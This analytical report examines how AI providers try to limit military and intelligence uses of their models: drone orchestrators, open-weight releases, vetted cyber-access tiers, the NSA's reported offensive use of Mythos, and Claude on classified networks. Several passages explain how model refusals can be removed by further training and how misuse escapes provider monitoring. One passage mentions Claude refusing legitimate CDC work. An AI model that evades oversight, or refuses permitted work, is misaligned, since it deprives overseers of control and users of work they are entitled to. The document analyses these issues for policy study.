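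A translator may also be involved after the attack. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes an imaginary undersea fight that an officer directs in plain language. One underwater vehicle reports that another has engaged the intruder, and the officer replies by ordering a damage assessment. The same language software would handle both messages, which belong to the last two steps in the table.

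A supplier could try to make the line checkable by giving the translator a fixed list of permitted outputs. The list might include commands to move, wait and report, but none to release a weapon. Anyone with access to the software could inspect the list, and the drones could reject any command not on it. This would work well for vehicles that carry separate weapons, but not for drones that attack by flying into the target, because a command to move can also be a command to attack.

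The Pentagon wants orchestrators partly for such drones. Its November announcement refers to using "low-cost consumable drones in mass". In an apparently related test on January 8, one drone led three others that struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. Auterion, the contractor that coordinated them, said a human had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

A model that turns a commander's aims into flight plans for explosive drones is part of the weapon, even if a human picked every target, while one that converts simple commands for unarmed vehicles can reasonably be considered separate from the weapon. OpenAI reportedly excludes "weapons integration", but that limit would be clear only if the company also specified which vehicles and commands its model may handle.

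### What a provider gives up with an open-weight model

OpenAI also had less control over its part of the contest than over ChatGPT. According to StartupTalky, it planned to supply only an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and perhaps some help installing it. In February it had not yet finalized its agreements with the two contractors.

There are practical reasons for this choice. According to the contest guidance, the orchestrator may eventually have to run on equipment with no connection to the cloud. OpenAI had released two suitable models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. The contractors could have downloaded them without asking OpenAI.

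A customer that runs such a model on its own computers sends OpenAI no requests to log or classify, so OpenAI cannot notice when a translator for reconnaissance drones starts sending explosive drones toward vehicles. OpenAI also has no account to suspend. It could withhold updates and further installation help, but the customer would lose little once the model is successfully installed.

Anyone with the files can also train the model further to remove its refusals. In the document that Biddle reported on, the Pentagon sought fewer refusals. If it had the files, it could make that change without asking OpenAI.

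OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that permits use for any purpose and that OpenAI cannot revoke. In a short accompanying usage policy, OpenAI asks users to obey the law. OpenAI can write a limit into its agreements with the two contractors, but those agreements do not bind anyone else who downloads the model.

This is a large exception to the safeguards that OpenAI has emphasized elsewhere. In late February, during negotiations over the company's Pentagon contract, Sam Altman told employees that it would deploy models only in the cloud and not on "edge systems", which can include aircraft and drones, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg had reported on the drone contest two weeks earlier. The two statements are compatible if Altman's promise covered only the models under that contract, but a cloud-only promise does not restrict models that can run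 outside the cloud.

A stricter license does not solve the problem, as Meta had already found. The license for Llama 2, its open-weight model from 2023, was on paper stricter than a defensive-only limit. It incorporated a policy that prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta could terminate the license of anyone who broke the rules, and that user then had to delete the model.

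In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used a Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work and question answering. The researchers, some of whom worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, had described the tool in a paper that June. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and contrary to its policy. Meta had no technical means of stopping that use, and a lawsuit in California, where the license places disputes, would have been very unlikely to make a Chinese military institute delete its copy.

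Meta found out about ChatBIT through the researchers' own publication, and a classified project would not normally publish its work. The episode does not prove that ChatBIT was useful or that the Chinese army deployed it. Reuters could not establish much about its abilities, and the researchers had trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogue records.

Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors, including Anduril, could use Llama. The contractors had a reason to care about permission, because an American court could order them to pay damages and the Pentagon might not want a product with a disputed license. A license can therefore influence a contractor such as Applied Intuition even when it has no effect on a foreign army. But this requires the contractor's lawyers to take the license seriously even if they don't expect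 Meta or OpenAI to detect a breach.

### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI published the principles that now govern all its national security work. The announcement, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), mentions growing work in "critical defensive areas", especially cyber defense and biosecurity. But the principles do not limit the company to defense. OpenAI states that it does not categorically exclude "offensive and defensive military operations" and that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed".

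Systems that automate much of the targeting process instead receive "heightened scrutiny". OpenAI's reviewers are to consider what the system does in that process, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can manage it effectively. The company compares its future decisions to case law, in which precedents gradually clarify a rule. It promises to share these decisions within the company, subject to legal and security obligations, but does not promise to make them public.

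The principles apply to existing partnerships as well as new ones. If Anduril asked to use its drone-defense model against ground vehicles, OpenAI would refuse, judging by the promise managers made to employees in 2024, but under the principles it would review the request. The two companies' agreement may contain a stricter rule, but neither has published it.

OpenAI gives several reasons for its position besides the difficulty of defining offense and defense. It argues that hard choices about protecting people, including the use of force, belong to governments that answer to their publics and act within the law, and that no one elected OpenAI. It also argues that the balance of power could shift against democracies if they lack advanced AI while authoritarian states have it, and that AI may help commanders act more precisely and make fewer errors.

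Although the argument about definitions is correct, a supplier can set a defensive-only limit without defining defense, by tying the limit to facts such as the type of target and the location. OpenAI already requires people to set the target type, area and duration for an autonomous system. Parameters clear enough to keep a weapon under human control are also clear enough to restrict it to targeting unmanned aircraft near a base.

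The argument from democracy does not rule out a defensive-only limit either. OpenAI refuses some uses even to accountable governments, such as force without appropriate human judgment, so it evidently accepts that a supplier may decline to take part. A company that declines to help plan air strikes does not prevent a government from ordering them. The government can use its own staff or another supplier, as the US government did after Google left Project Maven. This reply would be weaker if only one company had an adequate model.

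The remaining disagreement is over how much the limit would rule out. If OpenAI could help defend only against unmanned aircraft near a base, it couldn't help an invaded country find the crews that launch drones at its cities or hit military targets more accurately. Somebody who expects AI to save many lives this way can reasonably reject the limit. But OpenAI's own test will be harder to enforce. A system's records can show that it nominated a truck as a target 40 kilometers from the base it was supposed to protect. They can also show that an officer approved the strike after six seconds, but not whether the officer exercised appropriate judgment.

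## Cyber defense: vetted access programs and the NSA's use of Mythos

AI companies have come closer to an enforceable defensive-only limit in cyber defense than in drone defense. OpenAI and Anthropic check who a customer is, require it to test only systems it has permission to test, and withhold their strongest hacking capabilities from customers they haven't vetted. The National Security Agency (NSA) fits badly into such a program because it protects American government networks and also breaks into foreign ones. In 2026 it reportedly had access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for finding software flaws, first for its own networks and later for offensive operations.

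### Why attackers and defenders do the same work

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, one of its examples was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. To find such a flaw, a person or a model reads the code, notices a mistake and works out what would trigger it. They then confirm the flaw by crashing a test machine, since many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless.

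A defender needs the confirmation to decide what to repair first and to check that the repair works, while an attacker needs it to know that the attack will succeed. Up to this point the two have done the same work and may have sent a model the same requests. They differ only in whose machine they then try the flaw on and whether they report it to the people who can fix it. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw and the maintainers patched it, but an intelligence service could have kept it secret.

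A model that sees only the request therefore has little evidence of whether the use is defensive. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) acknowledged that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. Both companies have instead vetted their customers and relaxed their models' refusals for those who pass.

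### How the vetted programs work

OpenAI's program began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, its line of security products. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to the same request depends on the user's level of access. A user asks for a program that exploits a publicly known flaw. With an ordinary account, the model refuses or offers something harmless, such as a tool that checks for outdated versions. With a vetted account, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. If the user then asks it to run the exploit against an outside address, the model refuses even with a vetted account, but a more permissive version for specialized testers prepares the attack.

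That last request contains no proof that the user is allowed to test the address. The permission comes from OpenAI's earlier check on the customer, so the safeguard depends on that check and on the customer's honesty afterwards.

By December 2026, Daybreak had two tiers above ordinary access and Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, had three.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can get it |
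|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Sorting reported flaws, analyzing malware, responding to break-ins, checking patches | Individuals and organizations |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Authorized attacks on a system to test it, and controlled research on flaws | Organizations only |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Authorized test attacks, and development of exploits and offensive tools | Organizations only, up to 75 users |
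| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations only, up to 25 users |

OpenAI says an individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. Organizations describe their security work and the workspace they will use, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI has also tightened access as its models have improved. It reduces refusals for GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest flagship, only in the Red tier. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, requires a further approval.

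All Daybreak customers must limit their work to systems, accounts, networks and data that they own, operate or are explicitly authorized to test. OpenAI also forbids them to resell their access, build it into a product or pass it to outside users. A security company that wants to serve others must join a separate partner program, the *Daybreak Defense Network*. It can then offer a product with restricted outputs, or have its own trained staff operate the model and give customers the results.

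Anthropic is stricter about this. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, the customers of an approved security service receive only finished work that the service's staff have reviewed, and never prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model themselves. An integrator such as Palantir therefore could not use the program, under its published terms, to give soldiers direct access to these capabilities.

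The ban on passing access along addresses a problem that had already occurred. Unauthorized users gained access to Mythos through a third-party contractor in the model's first weeks, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

### Who joined Project Glasswing

Anthropic first released Mythos through Project Glasswing, whose members it selected. In April 2026 it named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, most of them unnamed. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly received access as well (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing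 cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)).

Anthropic mainly selected organizations by how much damage an attack on their software would do. For most of the June group, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company in that position has a strong reason to fix the flaws the model finds. But an organization can have a lot to protect and still attack others, so this test does not exclude the NSA.

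The launch partners were to use Mythos in their "defensive security work", and the other organizations were to scan their own and open-source software. Members agreed to share information and best practices where they could, and those that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The announcement does not mention a duty to report every flaw to the software's maker, although the members' contracts may contain one.

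In October 2026 Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into Specialized Access, a program for which it reviews each new applicant with the US government. The program's requirements for red teams, which attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, define "defensive" in a way that is easier to check than any other definition either company has published. In-house and government red teams must name their leader, give their approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance. Anthropic could ask to see that approval and compare it with the addresses in the team's requests.

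Anthropic also requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. It restricts the program on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated warnings. But organizations exempt from data retention can still take part, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. Large customers with secrets to protect are the most likely to want such arrangements, so Anthropic may be least able to monitor the customers whose misuse would do the most harm.

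There is some evidence that the restrictions have kept Mythos from ordinary criminals. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them used Mythos or the similarly capable Fable models. But few people had Mythos during those months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

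The programs have a gap that better monitoring would not close. A bank that runs Windows may search its own computers for flaws, and any flaw it finds in Windows also exists on millions of other computers. The rule about authorized systems limits where the customer tests, but not how it uses what it learns. If an employee writes down the flaw and uses other software to exploit it elsewhere, the provider's logs will show only a permitted test.

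### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Governments had run into the same difficulty in export law. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 41 of them in 2013, that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods require an export license. In December 2013, amid concern about sales of spyware to repressive governments, the group added controls on tools for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software" and on the technology for developing it, but not on the intrusion software itself. It defined intrusion software by function, as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and then either extracts or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions.

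An exploit that a researcher writes to confirm a flaw can do all of these things. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they might need a license to tell a foreign software maker about a flaw in its product. The department did not adopt the proposal, and American negotiators went back to the Wassenaar Arrangement to change the text.

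In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" from their export controls on intrusion software. Both terms refer to communication with those responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with a break-in. An exporter can send technical details of an exploit to the software's maker without a license, but may need one to send the same details to a spyware company. The exemption depends on who receives the technology and why, because the members could not separate defense from attack by what the technology did.

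The United States put the control into effect in March 2022, with a license exception for cybersecurity exports. An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission. The exception also excludes most government customers in countries that Washington considers a security concern. Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program likewise rely on the customer's identity and the system owner's permission. But Wassenaar applies only to exports, and does not stop each member's own intelligence services from breaking into foreign computers.

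### What is known about the NSA and Mythos

Axios' *Scoop* first reported in April 2026 that the NSA had Mythos. Two sources said the agency was using it, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had blacklisted Anthropic. One source said the NSA was among Glasswing's unnamed members. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model, but noted that other organizations mostly used it to scan their own systems. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

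In June the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the arrangement, that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* adds that the engineers were helping customize the model for "specialized applications". The Financial Times's sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

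*Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) says that the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then began testing Microsoft systems for flaws, and later explored offensive use. These articles repeat the Financial Times report without independently confirming it. They differ on how far the NSA had gone, and "exploring" offensive use could mean trials in a laboratory.

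It is not known whether the NSA has used Mythos to break into a foreign network. The Financial Times' sources did not know whether Anthropic's engineers were helping with active operations, and Curry writes that any live use is unclear.

It is also uncertain whether Glasswing's terms covered the offensive work. The best public evidence comes from a dispute over a different use of the model. Senator Mark Warner said in June that General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official replied that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-team exercise (Constantin, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, 2026). The official also said that the red teams' authority to use Mythos had come through Glasswing (Defense One, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos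 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

That statement ties Glasswing to the defensive tests but does not explain the offensive work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* calls the NSA's access a specialized arrangement within Glasswing, and one of Defense One's sources mentioned "prior arrangements" that might let the agency keep earlier versions. The NSA may have had separate terms for testing its own networks and for other uses, but neither it nor Anthropic has published any terms.

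That same month, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to pull back Mythos 5, the successor to the first version, and some NSA analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose it. So even an intelligence agency can lose access to a model at short notice. But the White House caused this cutoff, and it is much less likely that Anthropic could have cut off the NSA against the government's wishes.

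### A limit waived or a limit broken

If the Financial Times is right, Anthropic probably agreed to the offensive use. A company that sends engineers to customize its model for an agency would normally know the general purpose of the work. Anthropic could also authorize offensive use under the government exception in its usage policy. As reproduced by ConductAtlas, the exception allows Anthropic to adapt restrictions to a customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The NSA's public mission includes foreign intelligence, which US law authorizes it to collect.

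Offensive work for the NSA would not cross either of Anthropic's two red lines, and Amodei had already accepted cyber operations as a military use of Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* concludes that the company likely sees no conflict between this work and its values.

Anthropic might instead have sent its engineers for defensive work that the NSA later extended beyond defense, and engineers with security clearances could not freely tell their managers about classified operations. The public evidence does not rule this out, but this explanation fits poorly with the report that the engineers were customizing the model for specialized uses. Anthropic also has not publicly accused the agency of breaking an agreement.

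If Anthropic waived the limit, the episode does not show that a determined provider could not have enforced it. But a waiver for one Glasswing member could harm the others. Microsoft joined to make its software safer. If the NSA used Mythos to find flaws in Microsoft products and withheld them from Microsoft for use in its own operations, one member would have left another member's customers exposed. The reported tests of Microsoft systems may not have done this, since Microsoft could have agreed to them and received the results.

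### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The NSA can search for flaws without first deciding whether they will serve defense or attack. The US government makes that choice later, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw not publicly known submits it to a board whose members include the Treasury, the State Department, the CIA and the Pentagon. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations against how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do and how likely others are to find it.

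The rules favor telling the maker unless the government has an overriding interest in keeping the flaw secret. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year. The NSA runs the secretariat. The process has an exception for flaws the government obtains under confidentiality agreements with foreign or private partners. According to an unclassified government report, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. The report does not include a figure for those they kept secret.

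An exploit built by an intelligence agency can leak and be used against the public. The NSA reportedly kept a Windows flaw secret for more than five years and built an exploit for it, known as EternalBlue. After learning that others might have stolen the exploit, the agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world, disrupting British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

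Under this process, whether a search was defensive may not be decided until weeks or years after the model has answered. The AI provider has no seat on the board and may never learn the result. Even an NSA employee who truthfully says they are testing the agency's own network cannot promise that a flaw they find there will not later be used in an attack.

A provider could close much of this gap with a contract that requires the customer to report every confirmed flaw to the software's maker within, say, 90 days. If the model ran on the provider's servers, the provider would have its own record of what the model found and could ask the maker whether the report had arrived. A bank could easily accept these terms, but the NSA almost certainly would not, because it would have to give up its right to keep flaws secret and let a company hold a list of them.

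### Which customers the conditions can hold

Conditions that the provider can check work well when the customer is a bank. The bank can prove who it is and which systems it owns, and it has no business reason to break into other people's. A request to attack an unfamiliar address would stand out in the logs. If a rogue employee did misuse the model, the bank's managers would want to know, and American computer-crime law would support the provider. If the provider closed the account, it would lose only one customer among many.

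The security team of a weapons manufacturer can also qualify. Its job is to protect the company's own network, and Anthropic lets an organization limit access to named people in a separate workspace. These conditions offer less protection when a contractor also develops hacking tools for the military, because its defensive team might submit an identical application and could pass its findings to the colleagues who build those tools. In October 2026 Anthropic wrote that it took "a more cautious approach" to organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because of the risk that they would pass on or repurpose the capabilities. By December it had removed that passage from its public guidance, and it is unclear whether its practice also changed.

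The customer can also be a government agency. CISA, the civilian agency that protects federal networks, has no mission to break into foreign ones. Axios (2026) reported that CISA lacked Mythos in April, when the NSA already had it. By July, CISA was reportedly using the model to audit government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). The rule about authorized systems fits this work, and CISA has little reason to hide a flaw from the people who could fix it.

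Almost everything that supports the rule for other customers is missing at the NSA. US computer-crime law exempts lawfully authorized intelligence work. Rudd runs both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's offensive cyber operations. It is also unclear whose authorization counts. OpenAI forbids breaking into systems "without proper authorization", but an NSA lawyer could argue that the president's approval of an operation against an Iranian ministry is enough. Anthropic's wording for government red teams leaves less room for that argument, because only someone with authority over the ministry's systems could approve the test.

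A provider that wanted to supply only the NSA's defensive side could give the agency's red teams a separate account on the provider's own servers, restrict that account to a list of the agency's networks, and review the logs. This would prevent the agency from using the account to attack a foreign network directly, but the agency could still use what its red teams learned against foreign governments, because most governments run much of the same commercial software.

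## Claude on classified networks: what Anthropic could see and stop

Anthropic did not run Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks or receive its logs from them. In 2026 it told two federal courts that it could not see how the military used Claude there and could not switch it off.

### How Claude reached classified users

Anthropic says it began supporting American forces in June 2024. Late that year, it made Claude available on a Palantir platform cleared for information up to the "secret" level. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems.

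The platform ran on Amazon's cloud, which gave Anthropic an advantage over its competitors. Amazon supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud contract, and a defense official said Anthropic's tools were the easiest to install there (Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*). In February 2026 the Pentagon had two large generative models on its classified networks, of which only Claude was among the most advanced.

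In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, again through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic announced the models that June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), they are better with intelligence documents, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data, and they "refuse less" when working with classified material. An ordinary Claude model may decline to handle a secret document, which makes it useless to an intelligence analyst, so Anthropic relaxed some of the trained refusals before the models reached the network.

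Anthropic also relaxed its written rules, in a government addendum to its usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account. By January 2026, the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The addendum always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the company had never tested Claude for either use.

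Anthropic therefore had no defensive-only limit to enforce on these networks. The addendum also makes it more likely that Anthropic agreed to the NSA's reported offensive use of Mythos, since it had accepted offensive hacking by Pentagon users months before it announced that model. But Mythos may have had separate terms. The classified deployments still show how much a provider could find out about a breach of any limit, including a defensive-only one.

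### What Anthropic told the courts

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington after the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The Pentagon argued that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, replied in a declaration that Anthropic had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff could not log into a military system to change a model (AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026)).

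Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in Washington in April, describes how a model is deployed on a classified network. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The government tests and approves it before anyone uses it in operations. After that the model is static, meaning it does not learn from its users or change on its own. Anthropic cannot alter it remotely or read the prompts. Anthropic engineers with security clearances can work on an installed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision.

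Updates also depend on the Pentagon. A software company can often fix a program with a small patch, but Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud hosts then test the new model with prompts that imitate its intended uses, and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

The Pentagon produced no evidence against Anthropic, though it could inspect its own networks and had strong reason to contradict the company. That matters because Anthropic, accused of planning sabotage, had a motive to play down its access. On March 17, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" the company would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, did not repeat the claim. By August the California court could treat Anthropic's lack of access as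 undisputed.

### Which means of enforcement still work there

Anthropic's contract terms still apply on a classified network, but the court called them "a purely contractual limit" that the company has no technical means of enforcing. In the memo that justified the blacklisting, Michael referred to the terms of Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor". If a military unit broke those terms, Anthropic's only legal claim might therefore be against the contractor.

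Trained refusals stay in the model wherever it is deployed, and they affect government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous germs look similar whoever asks them. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC.

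Refusals are much less suited to the two limits Anthropic kept. Suppose someone on a classified network asks Claude to rank ten vehicles by threat. The use is permitted if an officer reads the ranking and decides what to do, but forbidden if a program reads it and fires, and the request may be identical in both cases. Refusals are also unlikely to stop mass surveillance, because a request to summarize one person's messages may be harmless while a hundred thousand such requests are not.

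Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which Anthropic's restrictions had obstructed a military operation. Anthropic had no way to tell whether this was because nobody had attempted a forbidden use or because somebody had and Claude had complied.

Claude Gov lacks most of the monitoring on Anthropic's commercial service, where safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. It has only a limited safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt. This safeguard cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The customer therefore holds some of the evidence that might reveal a breach.

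Anthropic also cannot withdraw a model that the military has installed. It can decline to supply newer models, which would matter eventually because they are much better, but the military could continue a forbidden use on the old model in the meantime.

### The Venezuela raid and the Minab strike

On January 3, 2026, US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the forces had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon learned of the question.

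The two sides disagree about what the executive meant. An administration official told *The Washington Post* that Anthropic had "expressed concern over the Maduro raid", according to CoinGeek's *Anthropic resists US military pressure to remove AI safeguards*. Anthropic denies signaling disapproval of any operation.

The court record almost certainly describes the same episode, though it names neither the raid nor Palantir. Michael declared that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned whether a use of Claude was proper. The California court found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, morality or law, or something else. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to the use.

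On either account, Anthropic had to ask another company whether Claude had been used in a famous military operation. In his memo, Michael listed that questioning among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk, while maintaining that the contract clearly permitted the use. A supplier that cannot see its customer's logs has few ways to learn about a breach other than asking, and other suppliers now have reason to hesitate before they ask.

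Amodei had no better information about the February 28 missile strike on the school in Minab. In June 2026, more than three months after the strike, he said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported. He could know from Pentagon policy and his own contract terms that a human was supposed to decide, but he would have needed the military's records to know what had happened.

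His answer is not evidence for or against Claude's involvement in the strike. If Claude was involved, the strike would still have been within Anthropic's rules as long as a person had chosen the target, but Anthropic could not confirm that from its own information either.

### Proving innocence by proving powerlessness

Anthropic's lawyers answered the charge that it could sabotage the military by writing that it "could not veto Department uses even if it wanted to". That is a good answer, but it also means that Anthropic could not enforce its own policy and had to take the Pentagon's word that it was respecting the two limits. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon crossed either limit, and its spokesperson has said it is a false narrative that the Pentagon wants to use Claude in ways they forbid.

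An unverifiable limit can still have some effect. Military lawyers read contracts, and an officer who knows that a use is forbidden may refuse to take part or may report it. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove Anthropic's two restrictions, which suggests it did not feel free to ignore them. But this is only weak evidence that the restrictions changed what the military did, because the Pentagon also objected on principle to any private company limiting its operations.

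Michael declared that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies that it sought any role in approving military operations. Even if Michael's account is right, the company would have learned only of uses the Pentagon chose to report.

### The Pentagon's reply: training is a form of control

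The Pentagon has a serious counterargument that a supplier can control what a model does without remote access. In February 2026 Michael described a mission in which "the model itself learns what you're trying to do" and stops working. Installed Claude models do not learn in this way, but a model trained to refuse certain requests could leave soldiers in the same position without anyone at Anthropic touching the system.

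After giving up the claim about remote access, the government's lawyers focused on arguing that Anthropic could secretly change a future model before delivery so that it reflected the company's "moral and policy judgments". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a majority of the appeals court in Washington found this fear reasonable. A month earlier, the judge in San Francisco had seen no basis for it, because the Pentagon tests each model and controls when to install the next.

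Wei and Shu (2026) make a more general version of the argument in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. Even without bad intentions, a supplier can shape what an army is able to do by training refusals into a model, by changing it in an update, or merely by being able to withdraw it. Wei and Shu conclude that the state should own the rules, the logs and the final approval, and should be able to replace any supplier's model with another. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments. Their proposal would protect an army from its supplier but leave the supplier with even less influence over how the army uses its model.

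The Pentagon is right that training is a form of control. A provider that trains a model to refuse strike planning is trying to control what the customer does with it, which is the purpose of a defensive-only limit. Testing does not fully remove the risk of hidden behavior, because it shows only how a model responds to the prompts testers try. But this risk applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier in itself than other "black box" models.

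A provider can reduce the suspicion of sabotage by listing in the contract the kinds of request the model will decline, and by supplying sample prompts so that the Pentagon can test the refusals before a mission depends on the model's answer. But the customer can then reject the model over those refusals, and a customer that insists on "any lawful use" probably would.

### Who holds the missing evidence

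Palantir is better placed than Anthropic to know what Claude does on a classified network. It built the software that sends requests to the model, so it should know which functions depend on Claude, and it may keep logs of their use. But it cannot pass classified records to Anthropic without the government's permission. It also has little commercial reason to report its largest customers to a supplier.

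The military could combine those logs with its own records of operations. To find out whether Claude had helped select a particular target, an investigator would need to know the prompts and answers, the model version, who approved the strike, and how long they took. Wei and Shu propose that the state keep such a record. The Pentagon seems to have been far from having one in February 2026, when it was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products.

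The Pentagon's inspector general is the most plausible independent check, because the office reports to Congress as well as to the secretary and can examine classified records. But the secretary can block an inquiry on national security grounds, in which case Congress must be told. An inspector general is also more likely to ask whether a use of Claude was lawful than whether it complied with a supplier's policy.

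No public rule appears to require Palantir, the military or the inspector general to give Anthropic any of this evidence. Anthropic's contract with Palantir may include a right to information, which would make the question about Venezuela routine, but neither company has published such a term. An inspector general could find that a unit had broken Anthropic's rules and classify the finding, and Anthropic would never learn of it.

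## Anthropic's contract limits and the courts

In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits from its contract terms, and two federal courts reached opposite results on whether the Pentagon could do that. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic could have made the Pentagon obey the limits. Under ordinary American law it probably could not have, because when the government breaks a software supplier's terms, the supplier can usually get money but not a court order making the government stop.

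### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

Anthropic's terms already included limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons when it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon had not treated these limits as a problem. While they were in force, a Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

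The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

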